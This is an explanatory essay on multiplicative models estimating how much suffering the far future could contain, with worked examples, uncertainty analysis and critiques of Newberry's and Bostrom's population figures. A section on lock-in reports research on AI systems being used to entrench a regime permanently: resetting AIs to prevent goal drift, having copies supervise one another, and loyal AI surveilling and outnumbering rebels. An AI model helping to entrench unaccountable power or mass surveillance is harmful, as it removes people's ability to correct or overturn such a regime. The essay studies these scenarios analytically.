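# Multiplicative factor models of how much suffering the future could contain

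## What is a multiplicative factor model of future suffering?

A multiplicative factor model estimates a total as the product of several separately estimated quantities. People use such models when nobody can measure the total but the parts seem easier to think about. The best-known example is the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate of star formation, the fraction of stars with planets and five other terms to estimate the number of detectable civilizations in the Milky Way. Similarly, a factor model of future suffering starts with the energy a civilization could command and multiplies it by other factors to estimate how much suffering that energy would sustain, over periods that may run to billions of years.

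In his essay *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, Tobias Baumann, who writes on reducing long-run suffering, finds it plausible to model future suffering as "a product of many independent factors", such as the degree of cooperation or conflict and the distribution of values. Factors are independent when knowing one doesn't help predict another. A product of many such factors tends toward a lognormal distribution, a lopsided spread of outcomes with a long upper tail. Baumann leaves open how wide the spread is, but he cares about the answer because it affects strategy. If the worst few percent of futures account for most expected suffering, it makes sense to study specific disasters; otherwise, it makes more sense to look for measures that help across many futures.

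Most people who ask this are longtermists, who think our effect on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Baumann (2022) announced his book *Avoiding the Worst* in *New book on s-risks* and described its main audience as longtermist effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Rozas, in *Review of the book*, picks out two premises behind Baumann's case. The first is temporal impartiality, the view that when someone lives is as morally irrelevant as where. The second is a forecast that the future will hold many more individuals than the present, if only because it will last so much longer.

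Some of these people also prioritize reducing suffering over creating happiness. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization, makes their case. The Center defines "s-risks" as risks of events that would cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts. The paper compares working against human extinction to buying lottery tickets over possible futures. A tiny portion of the tickets are utopias, others mix vast happiness with some serious suffering, and the bad ones contain suffering on an unprecedented scale. Someone who cares mostly about suffering would rather improve the tickets than buy more of them. The Center still works on s-risks, now mainly by researching conflict involving powerful AI systems, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025).

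The Center's argument is already a product of two factors, the resources that space colonization makes accessible and the portion of them used for purposes that involve suffering. The resources are so vast that total suffering would be enormous even if that portion were small. The essayist Brian Tomasik had made a similar argument with one more factor, the "suffering density" of computation. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) observes that life on a planet captures a tiny fraction of the energy its star radiates. A civilization that harnessed more of that energy could run orders of magnitude more computation, and total suffering would probably multiply as well unless the suffering density of that computation was exceedingly low.

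### The formula and its units

In full, the model is

S = R × f × d × i × T

where S is the total suffering in one possible future.

| Factor | What it measures | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| R, resources | The power available to the civilization | watts |
| f, sentient share | The fraction of R that supports minds able to feel | none (0 to 1) |
| d, suffering density | How many minds are suffering at a given time, per watt that goes to feeling minds | minds per watt |
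| i, intensity | How bad a year of that suffering is, relative to a year of a stated reference experience | none (a ratio) |
| T, duration | How long the state of affairs lasts | years |

Watts times minds per watt gives the number of minds suffering at the same time. Multiplying by T gives years of suffering, and multiplying by i converts these to years of suffering at the reference level. If the reference is a year of severe chronic pain, the answer is in years of severe chronic pain. Modelers who want a ready-made scale can use Welfare Footprint's *Pain Intensity Categories*, which are standardized definitions for grading how unpleasant an experience is.

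The factors multiply because each one scales whatever the others deliver. If the civilization doubles its power and changes nothing else about how it lives, twice as many feeling minds run, twice as many of them suffer, and S doubles. More formally, let E be all the energy the civilization uses over the period, F the part of it that runs feeling minds, and M the total number of years that minds spend suffering. Then

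S = (E/T) × (F/E) × (M/F) × (S/M) × T

and everything on the right except S cancels. The five terms are R, f, d, i and T, as averages over the whole period, so the formula also covers a future in which power use grows or in which several kinds of mind suffer in different ways. It holds by definition. Only the numbers that people put into it can be wrong.

The World Health Organization's burden-of-disease method uses a shorter product of the same kind. *The Global Burden of Disease concept* explains that years lived with disability equal the number of new cases times a disability weight times the average duration in years. The weight runs from 0 for perfect health to 1 for death, so a thousand cases of an illness with a weight of 0.2 that lasts five years come to 1,000 weighted years. Duration in this formula is the length of one person's illness, whereas T is the length of the whole state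 of affairs, during which individual minds may come and go. T is defined this way because R × f × d already counts how many are suffering at any moment.

### A worked example

Take a civilization with 10^24 watts, about 0.3 percent of the Sun's output and some fifty billion times what humanity used in 2020. Suppose a thousandth of that power runs feeling minds (f = 0.001), which makes 10^21 watts. Let each mind be human-like and draw 20 watts, the figure that Wang (2026), in *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, gives for the human brain. That is enough for 5 × 10^19 minds. If each spends a tenth of its time suffering, 5 × 10^18 of them are suffering at any moment, and d is 0.1 divided by 20, or 0.005 per watt. Set i = 1, so that their suffering is exactly as bad as the reference, and let the situation last a billion years:

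10^24 × 0.001 × 0.005 × 1 × 10^9 = 5 × 10^27 person-years

Dividing any one factor by a thousand divides S by a thousand. S falls to 5 × 10^24 if a millionth of the power runs feeling minds instead of a thousandth. It falls to the same value if the share stays at a thousandth but the civilization lasts a million years instead of a billion. In a sum, a large error in a small term barely changes the total, but in a product, an error in any factor changes the total by the same proportion, and a single zero makes the total zero. The same reasoning applies to Tomasik's proviso about density. If a civilization's power grows ten billion times over, the suffering per watt must shrink by more than a factor of ten billion for the total to go down.

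Because the model measures total suffering, it faces an objection that Rozas makes to Baumann's definition of s-risks, which also uses total suffering. A galaxy could be full of beings whose lives are amazing, except that each feels a very mild unpleasant sensation for some minutes. With enough beings, the total suffering would be astronomical. In the example above, cutting i to one ten-thousandth still leaves 5 × 10^23 reference years, equivalent to eight billion people suffering continuously at the reference level for sixty trillion years. Many readers will not want to call that a catastrophe. Rozas considers two alternatives, measuring average well-being and counting the lives in which bad outweighs good, but concedes that both also have unpalatable implications.

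### Keeping density and intensity apart

Density and intensity are easy to confuse, because a rise in either means more suffering per watt. In a 2012 blog post, Carl Shulman compared the pleasure and the pain that optimized hardware could produce per joule of energy. The philosopher Simon Knutsson replied that such figures are rates, like miles per hour, and don't determine intensity. Knutsson (2017) wrote that hardware could stack units of pain on top of each other to make one experience more intense, or place them next to each other to produce more experiences of lower intensity.

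In the formula, d is the number of simultaneous experiences per unit of energy, and i is the intensity of each experience relative to a reference level. Pain per unit of energy is therefore d × i. Suppose one watt supports one mind, which suffers at ten times the reference level. Then d = 1, i = 10, and their product is 10. A modeler who sets d = 10 because the watt yields ten units of pain, and then multiplies by an intensity of 10, counts intensity twice and gets 100.

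Knutsson doubts that such units mean much. To say whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, we would first have to know what a unit of each is, and he thinks pleasure and pain may raise a similar problem. He mainly criticizes comparisons of pleasure with pain. The factor model avoids that part of the problem because it never subtracts one from the other, but it still requires "ten times as bad as the reference" to have a definite meaning.

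### From single guesses to distributions

Nobody knows the five factors well, so an estimate of the total has to reflect the uncertainty in each of them. A probability distribution gives the possible values of a quantity and how likely each one is. Suppose a quantity has five equally likely values: 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Each step up is one order of magnitude, a factor of ten, so the values span four orders. The median is the middle value, 100. The mean, or expected value, is the average with each value weighted by its probability, which here is 11,111 divided by 5, or about 2,222. The mean is about 22 times the median because the largest value raises the mean without affecting the median. A percentile is the value at or below which a given percentage of outcomes fall, so 1,000 is the 80th percentile here.

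The gap between the median and the mean can be far wider with real estimates. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, collected published estimates for each term of the Drake equation, drew one at random for each, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. The resulting estimates of the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy had a median of 100 and a mean of 53 million.

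The worked example behaves in much the same way. Let each of its five factors be ten times lower than the guess, equal to it or ten times higher, with equal chances and independently of the others. That makes 243 combinations, and their totals run from 5 × 10^22 to 5 × 10^32 person-years. The median is the original answer, 5 × 10^27. Yet only 51 of the combinations, 21 percent, give that answer, and in 102 of them, 42 percent, the total is at least a hundred times larger or smaller. The mean is about 3.5 × 10^30, nearly 700 times the median. (Each factor averages 3.7 times its guess, and 3.7 to the fifth power is about 693.)

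Multiplying five best guesses and reporting only the result hides all of this. Sandberg and colleagues say that people who use single numbers implicitly claim complete certainty about every parameter. They illustrate the problem with a toy galaxy of 100 billion stars. The chance that intelligent life arises at a star is the product of nine factors, and all we know about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. That gives an average of 100 inhabited stars and a 3.7 × 10^-44 chance that the galaxy is empty. When they drew the factors at random instead, the galaxy was empty 21.45 percent of the time.

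The mean in the toy galaxy is still 100, since the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means, but the median is only about 9. The error from multiplying best guesses therefore depends on whether the guesses are means or medians. Multiplying means in the toy galaxy overstated the typical outcome, while multiplying medians in the suffering example gave a result far below the mean.

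### Social causes and accounting quantities

The formula S = R × f × d × i × T does not include cooperation and values, the factors that Baumann himself names. These are social causes, which affect S through the formula's five accounting quantities. A civilization whose ruling values ignore suffering might run more feeling minds for profit, which raises f, and treat them worse, which raises d and i. If f, d and i each rise tenfold, S rises a thousandfold. Conflict could also affect d and i. For example, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes a case in which a faction without compassion threatens to create suffering to extort a compassionate one.

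This affects how to read the word "independent" in Baumann's proposal. Even if the social causes vary independently, the accounting quantities probably do not, because one cause can push several of them in the same direction. Suppose the five factors in the example always move together, with a one-third chance each that all are low, all are as guessed or all are high. The median stays at 5 × 10^27, but the mean rises to about 1.7 × 10^32, about 48 times the mean with independent factors.

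A product of social causes is also a riskier claim than the accounting formula, which is true by definition. The claim that suffering is proportional to a measure of conflict times a measure of indifference is a hypothesis about how societies work, and it may be false. It implies that there would be no suffering without conflict. But Tomasik's list of possible sources of future suffering includes wild animals that settlers might spread to other planets, and those animals would suffer no matter how well the settlers cooperated.

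## How large could the resources be, and how long could a bad state last?

In the worked example, a civilization has 10^24 watts for a billion years. Either figure could be off by many orders of magnitude. Newberry (2021) found no serious earlier attempt to estimate the expected number of future lives and made his own in *How many lives does the future hold?*, a technical report for the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford. He multiplies how long humanity might last by how many lives its resources could support per century. For every setting beyond Earth, he bases the second number on starlight, so his product includes both R and T.

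### Newberry's estimates

Newberry first estimates how many people would live if humanity never left Earth. Earlier researchers had inferred from the age of our species that the natural risk of extinction is probably below 1 in 87,000 per year, which suggests at least 87,000 more years. Mammal species last 1 to 10 million years on average, and mass extinctions happen once every 30 to 100 million years. Newberry settles on a million years, or 10,000 centuries. He assumes the population stays at 11 billion, the United Nations' projection for 2100. If each person lives about a century, that makes roughly 10^14 lives, a thousand times as many as there have been so far.

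If people settle the Solar System, sunlight limits the population. The Sun emits about two billion times the power that reaches Earth, so Newberry multiplies 11 billion lives per century by two billion to get about 2 × 10^19. For duration, he uses a range from a million years to the Sun's remaining five billion, treats every value in between as equally likely, and takes the average of 2.5 billion years.

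He estimates the Milky Way's population by multiplying the Solar System's by the number of stars, at least 100 billion. The maximum duration is now ten trillion years, by which time very few new stars will form. The average is about five trillion years, which he halves to allow for the possibility that the vacuum of space is unstable and will one day collapse. The last setting is the affectable universe, the region we could still influence by sending something out from Earth. He multiplies the galaxy's population by about four billion galaxies and keeps the duration the same.

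Newberry then repeats the calculation for digital persons, minds that run on computers and matter morally as people do. He assumes that they use 1 percent of the available power and that each needs about 20 watts, as a human brain does. One percent of the Sun's output is roughly 10^24 watts, which would support about 10^23 digital persons after rounding up.

| Setting | Centuries | Lives per century | Total lives in Newberry's table | Total from the inputs in his text |
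|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, from the age of our species | 10^3 | 10^10 | 10^13 | 10^13 |
| Earth, from mammal species | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 | 10^14 |
| Earth, from mass extinctions | 10^6 | 10^10 | 10^16 | 10^16 |
| Earth, digital | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 | 10^27 |
| Solar System, digital | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 | 10^41 |
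| Milky Way, digital | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 | 10^44 |
| Affectable universe | 10^10 | 10^35 | 10^45 | 10^50 |
| Affectable universe, digital | 10^10 | 10^44 | 10^54 | 10^54 |

The last column redoes the multiplication, which greatly changes the rows for the Milky Way and the affectable universe. Newberry puts the Milky Way's capacity at 10^25 lives per century, but 2 × 10^19 lives per star times 10^11 stars is 2 × 10^30. The same error carries over to the affectable universe. The digital rows confirm that there is an error. Digital persons outnumber biological ones by about 10^4 to 1 on Earth and in the Solar System, but by 10^9 to 1 in the Milky Way, though nothing about digital minds has changed. With the corrected capacity, the Milky Way ratio is again 10^4 to 1.

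Newberry's figures contain smaller mismatches. He gives the Milky Way scenario a duration of 2.5 trillion years, then says the affectable universe scenario lasts "the same" time but gives it as 50 trillion. He puts the number of reachable galaxies at 20 billion in one place and 8 billion in another, and his average of four billion fits only the lower figure. Each mismatch changes a total by about one order of magnitude or less.

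The example Newberry uses to show that his conclusion is robust has a larger problem. He imagines an "extremely conservative reader" who gives humanity a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling the Solar System and no chance of going further. This reader also expects only a trillionth of humanity's resources to support digital persons, who use resources a billion times more efficiently than biological ones. Newberry reports that even this reader should expect 10^28 lives. But a 10^-4 chance of 10^27 biological lives gives an expected 10^23, and digital persons add only a tenth of a percent. His total is higher than it would be if biological settlement of the Solar System were certain. Newberry's totals come from a Monte Carlo model, which repeatedly draws inputs at random, and wide input ranges can raise the mean above the product of the point values. They would have to raise it a hundred-thousandfold,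 though, and his report gives no ranges for this reader that could do so. The safer figure is 10^23, which is still a billion times his Earth-only estimate.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, reproduce the Milky Way row with the mistaken capacity of 10^25. The error makes their total too low, so it doesn't weaken their argument that the future is vast. Their own main estimate of the expected number of future beings is 10^24, and a 0.1 percent chance of settling the Solar System would be enough to yield that. They explain that such estimates vary so much between authors because, when scenarios differ by many orders of magnitude, the largest scenario given any real probability tends to determine the expected number, and how the rest of the probability is divided hardly matters.

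### Bostrom's counts

Newberry compares his results with two older figures from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, 10^35 biological lives and 10^58 digital ones. For the biological figure, Bostrom (2014), in *How big is the cosmic endowment?*, a passage from his book *Superintelligence*, assumes that a tenth of the reachable stars have a planet that is habitable or that settlers could make so, that each such planet holds a billion people for a billion years, and that each person lives a century. The Arbital article *Cosmic endowment* puts the number of reachable stars at about 4 × 10^20. A tenth of that, times a billion people, times ten million centuries, is 4 × 10^35 lives.

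Bostrom estimates the number of possible digital lives by dividing the available computer operations by the number needed to simulate a human brain for a century. He assumes that solar collectors surround every reachable star and that computers run close to the physical minimum of energy per operation. *Superintelligence 8*, a discussion guide to his book, gives a total of at least 10^85 operations, or 10^58 simulated lives, which implies 10^27 operations per life.

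Newberry's corrected figure for biological lives in the affectable universe, 2 × 10^50, is about 5 × 10^14 times Bostrom's. Both estimates assume 4 × 10^20 stars, but Newberry's civilization lasts 2,500 times as long and has 2 × 10^19 people per star, compared with Bostrom's average of 10^8. Bostrom meant his estimate to be conservative and says that rotating space habitats would add many orders of magnitude. Bostrom counts how many people could exist, while Newberry wants an expected number and treats these totals as scenarios that still need probabilities.

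Both estimates count lives, not suffering. Bostrom stipulates that the simulated people live "rich and happy lives", though he adds that we had better make sure they really are happy. To get S, a modeler has to multiply the number of lives by the years in each life, the share of those years spent suffering, and the intensity i. For example, if Newberry's 10^30 digital lives in the Solar System each lasted a century, with a tenth of that time spent suffering at the reference level, S would be 10^31 person-years.

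The counts also rest on the assumption that the future consists of individuals who resemble us enough to count. Newberry explicitly assumes that "human-life-equivalents" will remain a morally meaningful unit over cosmological time. A commenter on Bostrom's passage doubts this, since advanced societies might be more like swarms, whose members have no clear identity and perhaps no capacity to suffer. This is a reason to keep R in watts in the factor model and use f and d to account for who is suffering.

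### Resources in watts

Earth receives about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, and the Sun's total output is about 4 × 10^26 watts. If other stars were as bright as the Sun on average, the Milky Way would supply 4 × 10^37 watts, and four billion such galaxies would supply more than 10^47 watts. R can therefore span thirty orders of magnitude, depending on how far settlement goes. Newberry's best guesses for duration range from a million to 2.5 trillion years, which is only about six orders of magnitude.

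The speed of light and the expansion of the universe limit R. Because the expansion is accelerating, distant galaxies keep moving permanently out of reach, and slower probes can reach fewer of them. Bostrom considers probes traveling at 50 and 99 percent of the speed of light and treats the results as close to upper bounds on what our descendants could acquire. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) cite a prediction that in about 150 billion years travelers will be able to reach only a few dozen nearby galaxies.

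The available energy could exceed what stars give off as light. Newberry notes that stars will radiate less than 0.1 percent of their mass as light, and that feeding matter into black holes might release far more energy. Bostrom mentions waiting until the universe is colder, when computing takes less energy. But drawing more power from a finite stock uses it up sooner, so R and T can't both grow without limit.

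Other things could keep R well below these ceilings. Bostrom's figures assume that no alien civilizations are in the way. If there are some, their borders may be the first obstacle to expansion. Populations may also stay smaller than the available resources could support. Greaves and MacAskill note that richer societies tend to have fewer children, which has led some writers to conjecture that the human population might decline indefinitely after leveling off around 2100, no matter how many people Earth could feed. Newberry's totals assume that settlers fill each setting to its capacity, and that they do so quickly compared with the time they have. He notes that even hundreds of thousands of years would count as quick if settlement lasts billions of years.

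His method for averaging durations also produces a high estimate. He treats every lifespan from one million to five billion years as equally likely, which gives a Solar System civilization less than a 0.2 percent chance of lasting under ten million years. If each order of magnitude were equally likely instead, the median would drop from 2.5 billion years to about 70 million. The mean would drop much less, to about 590 million, because the longest durations would still account for most of it.

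### How values or institutions could lock in

All of those durations describe how long a civilization survives. T is how long one bad state lasts within it, which could be much shorter. A civilization might last ten trillion years and stop mistreating its digital minds in the first century. Some suffering would continue without anyone enforcing it. For example, wild animals that settlers had spread to other planets, one of Tomasik's cases, would go on breeding after the settlers lost interest. But where suffering depends on what powerful people want or how institutions work, T can be long only if those things persist.

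Greaves and MacAskill use the name "washing-out hypothesis" for the opposing view that the expected effects of what we do now fade quickly enough for the near future to matter more. Their counterexample is a persistent state, a condition of the world that can be expected to last extremely long once entered. Extinction is one such state, and the question is whether a living society could be another.

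Finnveden and colleagues argue that a bad state could be locked in, given artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They define lock-in by predictability. A feature of the future is locked in when its long-run outcome was once notably uncertain, but only a much smaller set of outcomes now has any real chance. Under this definition, a feature can be locked in even if someone is able to change it, as when a ruler could free his captives but never will.

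Their argument has three steps, the first of which is preserving values. Written laws leave gaps, and later generations dispute what the drafters would have wanted. An institution could instead store whole minds, either detailed simulations of its founders' brains or AI systems that had studied the founders at length, and consult them on new cases. Digital copies need not decay. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1 percent chance of corruption before the next check, a majority vote among three copies goes wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and among five copies about once in 100,000. Adding more copies reduces the error rate exponentially. If the copies are stored far apart, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack can destroy them all.

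The institution must also keep acting on those values. People who carry out orders have desires of their own, and they age and die. AI systems that shared the institution's goals could replace them. These systems would have to keep learning as the world changed, and learning might shift their goals. To limit this, the institution could regularly reset them to an earlier version, have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and put important decisions to a vote. In the extreme, it could ban any line of thought that seemed likely to change anyone's values.

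Finally, the institution can last only if nobody overthrows it. Finnveden and colleagues suppose that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set it up together. It could then run enough loyal AI systems to outnumber the potential rebels and watch every rebel. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten people mainly because dust blocks the sunlight that crops need, but machines with nuclear power or stored energy could wait for the dust to settle. The institution could move to other stars before the Sun made Earth uninhabitable.

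*Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, adds some less deliberate routes to persistence. Rulers might live indefinitely, as biological people or as digital copies. They might also design their successors. A dictator whose subjects had been built to approve of him would not need to spy on them. If star systems prove much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claims them first could hold them forever, even without a world government.

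MacAskill also argues that lock-in can happen in stages. A regime that is secure for 10 years could use them to secure the next 20, then the next 40, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose, for illustration, that each stage has a 90 percent chance of success and lasts twice as long as the one before. The chance of completing twenty stages is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent, and a regime that completes them will have lasted more than ten million years. If the risk of failure were instead 10 percent every decade, a regime would last about a century on average.

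All of this applies to humane regimes as well as cruel ones. Finnveden and colleagues note that people might want to make basic human rights permanent, and that some stability may be needed to stop bad values from ever locking in. However, MacAskill thinks the people most likely to become global dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic, and that some might torture their enemies for entertainment.

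### Reasons to doubt near-permanent lock-in

History gives reason to doubt that a bad state could last a million years. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve, and nothing people have deliberately built has come close to a million. MacAskill replies that past turmoil doesn't imply future turmoil. A roulette ball moves wildly before it settles into a slot, and the main causes of upheaval, such as death, new technology and foreign rivals, might all disappear. This is a fair reply to the claim that lock-in is impossible, but it doesn't make lock-in likely, because every one of those causes would have to disappear without a new one replacing it. The evidence on how much ending death would stabilize a regime is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China.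 They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which abolishing aging would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years.

The weakest step in the technical argument is the claim that the AI systems' goals could be kept from drifting. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and if the same is true of AGI, new experience might change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could probably prevent this, but they say they can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift. They are more confident in the other two steps. Their main doubt about the third is cybersecurity, since a single hack might devastate a highly centralized world.

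The safest way to prevent drift would be to stop learning altogether. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a stable society could last millions of years on Earth, partly because it could do so even if it stagnated completely. But a society that froze its technology too early might never leave Earth. Staying there would limit T to about a billion years and R to one planet's resources, so the most credible kind of lock-in is not the kind that produces the largest totals.

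Reflection might also undo bad values. If careful moral thinking leads everyone to similar conclusions, as it might if there are objective moral truths, an institution that kept thinking would eventually reach those conclusions whatever its starting point. Only institutions that refused to think about certain questions could keep their original values. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and hope that such refusals would be rare. This is only partly reassuring for an estimate of future suffering, because a regime committed to cruelty has more reason than most to refuse.

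Finnveden and colleagues argue that such an institution is feasible, but they don't estimate how likely people are to build one. They concede that almost nobody might want an institution whose goals its own founders couldn't later change, and they see getting rival powers to agree as a larger obstacle than cost. But they also argue that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. This assumes that it doesn't go extinct first.

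Over billions of years, aliens become the most likely source of disruption. The best models known to Finnveden and colleagues suggest that we won't see another civilization for billions of years, so aliens matter for trillion-year states but not for million-year ones. Aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and they would put the probability that this is possible at 20 percent or more. The chance of a trillion-year bad state is much smaller, since somebody must also build the institution, its values must cause suffering, and nobody from outside can interrupt it. MacAskill expects the variance in how valuable the future could be, a measure of how open it still is, to fall by about a third this century.

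### Expected duration when the ending rate is uncertain

All these arguments bear on how likely a state is to end in any given year. The simplest model treats that chance as a constant, λ. A state then survives t years with probability (1 − λ)^t, which is close to e^(−λt) when λ is small, and it lasts 1/λ years on average. For example, Newberry's first duration, 87,000 years, is the average for a risk of 1 in 87,000 per year. The median is shorter, about 0.69/λ.

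Nobody knows λ for a future society, and the uncertainty changes the answer more than one might expect. Suppose a bad state is equally likely to be fragile, with λ = 10^-3 per year, or durable, with λ = 10^-9. The fragile kind lasts a thousand years on average and the durable kind a billion. The expected duration is halfway between those averages:

0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 1,000,000,000 ≈ 500 million years

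Averaging the two rates first would instead give a λ of about 0.0005 and a duration of 1/0.0005, or 2,000 years, which is too short by a factor of 250,000. The state has one rate throughout, and we don't know which, so there is a 50% chance that the higher rate never applies. Averaging the rates would be right if one of them were picked at random each year, because every state would then soon face the higher rate.

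An observer could learn whether the state is durable or fragile by seeing how long it lasts. If it still exists after 1,000 years, the probability that it is durable rises from 50 to 73 percent, since only 37 percent of fragile states last that long. After 10,000 years, the probability is above 99.99 percent. The observer's estimate of the chance that the state ends in the coming year falls from 1 in 2,000 at the start to about 1 in 20 million after 10,000 years, even though the state hasn't changed.

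The median duration in this example is about 11,000 years, so the expected duration of 500 million years is typical of neither fragile nor durable states. It is still the right number for calculating expected suffering if the other factors don't depend on T.

Newberry uses the same asymmetry to defend his million-year estimate for Earth. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about 17 percent. If that risk never changed, humanity would last less than six centuries on average. But if there is an even chance that people survive the dangerous period and then last a million years, the expected duration is about 500,000 years. One must be nearly certain that the risk will never fall to bring the expected duration down by several orders of magnitude.

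The same applies to someone who doubts lock-in and gives the durable rate a 1 percent chance instead of 50 percent. The expected duration is still about ten million years, while averaging the rates would suggest about a thousand. If the possible rates form a smooth spread reaching down toward zero, instead of just two values, the durations can have a power-law tail. And if there is even a 1 percent chance that nothing can end the state, the expected duration is infinite unless physics limits it. If the limit is ten trillion years, when star formation has nearly stopped, that 1 percent chance alone adds 100 billion years to the mean.

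## What share of resources would go to minds that suffer, and how badly?

A regime could control a galaxy for a trillion years without causing any suffering if it used none of its energy to run minds that can feel. How much suffering each watt produces depends on f, d and i, and the evidence on these is much weaker than the evidence on starlight. Most of that weaker evidence comes from surveys of experts, measurements of the brain's energy use and people's ratings of their own pain.

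### The sentient share

Wild animals are the most familiar example of a large population of minds that could suffer. Settlers might make planets such as Mars habitable, or send small capsules of life to other stars. Tomasik notes that many more planets may be able to support life than already have it. But animals would use very little of a spacefaring civilization's power. Earth intercepts about 4 × 10^-10 of the Sun's output, and its plants turn well under 1 percent of that into food. If a civilization collected all its stars' light and kept one Earth-like planet of animals per star, f would be below 10^-11. If it never collected starlight on that scale, f would be far larger, because R would be small too. Tomasik suspects that spreading wild animals may not matter much in the end. Making a planet habitable takes at least thousands of years, while he expects digital minds within a few hundred,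 and they don't need habitable planets.

Simulations could contain far more animals than planets could. Tomasik points out that almost any planet could be turned into computers that simulate wildlife, while few could support real wildlife. A civilization that wanted to know how common aliens are might simulate evolution on many kinds of planets, including all the creatures that die in pain soon after birth. Rival AI systems might simulate possible battles in enough detail that the simulated fighters feel something.

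Digital workers might also suffer. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts, including AI researchers, philosophers, forecasters and researchers on digital minds, which they defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. Respondents expected companies to produce most of the digital minds that exist ten years after the first one (the median estimate was 65 percent), and only a tenth to be designed for socializing with people. Tomasik argues that even an AI system built only to make paper clips would need intelligent robots to run its mines and factories, and that these robots might be able to suffer.

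Parts of a program might also feel, even if nobody thinks of the program as a mind. Tomasik calls these "suffering subroutines" and gives the example of a learning algorithm so similar to the pain processing in our brains that we would say it suffers. An AI system might run huge numbers of them because they are useful. Caviola and Saad's respondents disagreed about what share of digital minds people would create on purpose. The median answer was 37 percent, but large groups put the figure near zero or near 100 percent.

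The survey's growth forecasts imply a rough value for f, which no respondent estimated directly. Caviola and Saad asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040. They then asked how long it would take for all digital minds together to have the same capacity to be benefited or harmed as a given number of humans. The median answers were five years for a billion humans and ten years for a trillion. If each human-equivalent mind drew 20 watts, as a human brain does, a billion would need 2 × 10^10 watts, or a thousandth of the power humanity used in 2020. A trillion would need as much power as humanity used that year. So f would be about 0.001 after five years and would approach 1 after ten, unless power supplies or efficiency had grown a great deal. Respondents disagreed widely, and among those who thought the thresholds would ever be reached,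 the mean answers were 89 years for a billion and almost 500 for a trillion.

All the digital routes depend on computers being able to feel. Caviola and Saad's respondents gave a median probability of 90 percent that digital minds are possible in principle and 73 percent that someone will ever create one. The main argument in favor is that experience seems to depend on how a brain functions rather than what it is made of. Suppose surgeons replaced a brain's cells one at a time with artificial parts that did the same job. The person would think and behave as before, and it would be strange if their experience faded during the process. Skeptics reply that experience might require living tissue or something that no current theory describes. Even if digital minds are possible, civilization might collapse before building any, or decide not to build them.

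Caviola and Saad acknowledge that their respondents probably lean toward believing in digital minds, because they recruited many of them through research groups on the subject. A broader survey gave similar estimates. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) reports that 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public gave median estimates of 25 to 30 percent for AI with subjective experience by 2034. Caviola and Saad's medians were 20 percent by 2030 and 40 percent by 2040. Another survey, by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, asked respondents which groups have some conscious members. According to *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), 6 percent chose current AI systems and 39 percent chose future ones. The question had no "don't know" option, so the 61 percent who did not choose future AI systems may include many who were unsure.

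Current AI systems give only weak evidence about what machines could feel in a million years. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) combines many theories of consciousness, weighted by how plausible experts find them. Overall, the evidence is against consciousness in large language models, though not decisively, and strongly in favor of it in chickens. Under some of the theories taken alone, the evidence favors consciousness in language models.

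None of these percentages is a value of f. A 73 percent chance that digital minds will ever exist doesn't measure how much power they would get, but a modeler can use it to weight two cases. If digital minds never exist, f depends entirely on people and animals, whose share of a star-harvesting civilization's power might be less than a hundred-billionth. If digital minds do exist, f could be anywhere from a similarly tiny value to nearly 1. Newberry's figure of 1 percent for digital persons is one guess within that range. The plausible values of f therefore span at least eleven orders of magnitude, and the surveys narrow that range very little.

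### Suffering density

Density depends on how much power each sentient mind needs and how much of its time it spends suffering. In the worked example, each mind needs 20 watts and suffers a tenth of the time.

A biological human brain runs on about 20 watts, but computers doing the same work might need much more or much less. Caviola and Saad report an estimate that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 computer operations per second. Bostrom's figure of 10^27 operations for a simulated century is about 3 × 10^17 per second, or 300 times as many. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 low-precision operations per second on 700 watts. Physics also sets a minimum energy for ordinary computing, because erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. The last two rows of the table assume, for illustration, that each operation erases a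 thousand bits.

| How the mind runs | Watts per mind | Minds per watt |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 chips, 3 × 10^17 operations per second | 200,000 | 0.000005 |
| 2022 chip, 10^15 operations per second | 700 | 0.0014 |
| Human brain | 20 | 0.05 |
| Near the physical minimum, 3 × 10^17 operations per second | 1 | 1 |
| Near the physical minimum, 10^15 operations per second | 0.003 | 300 |

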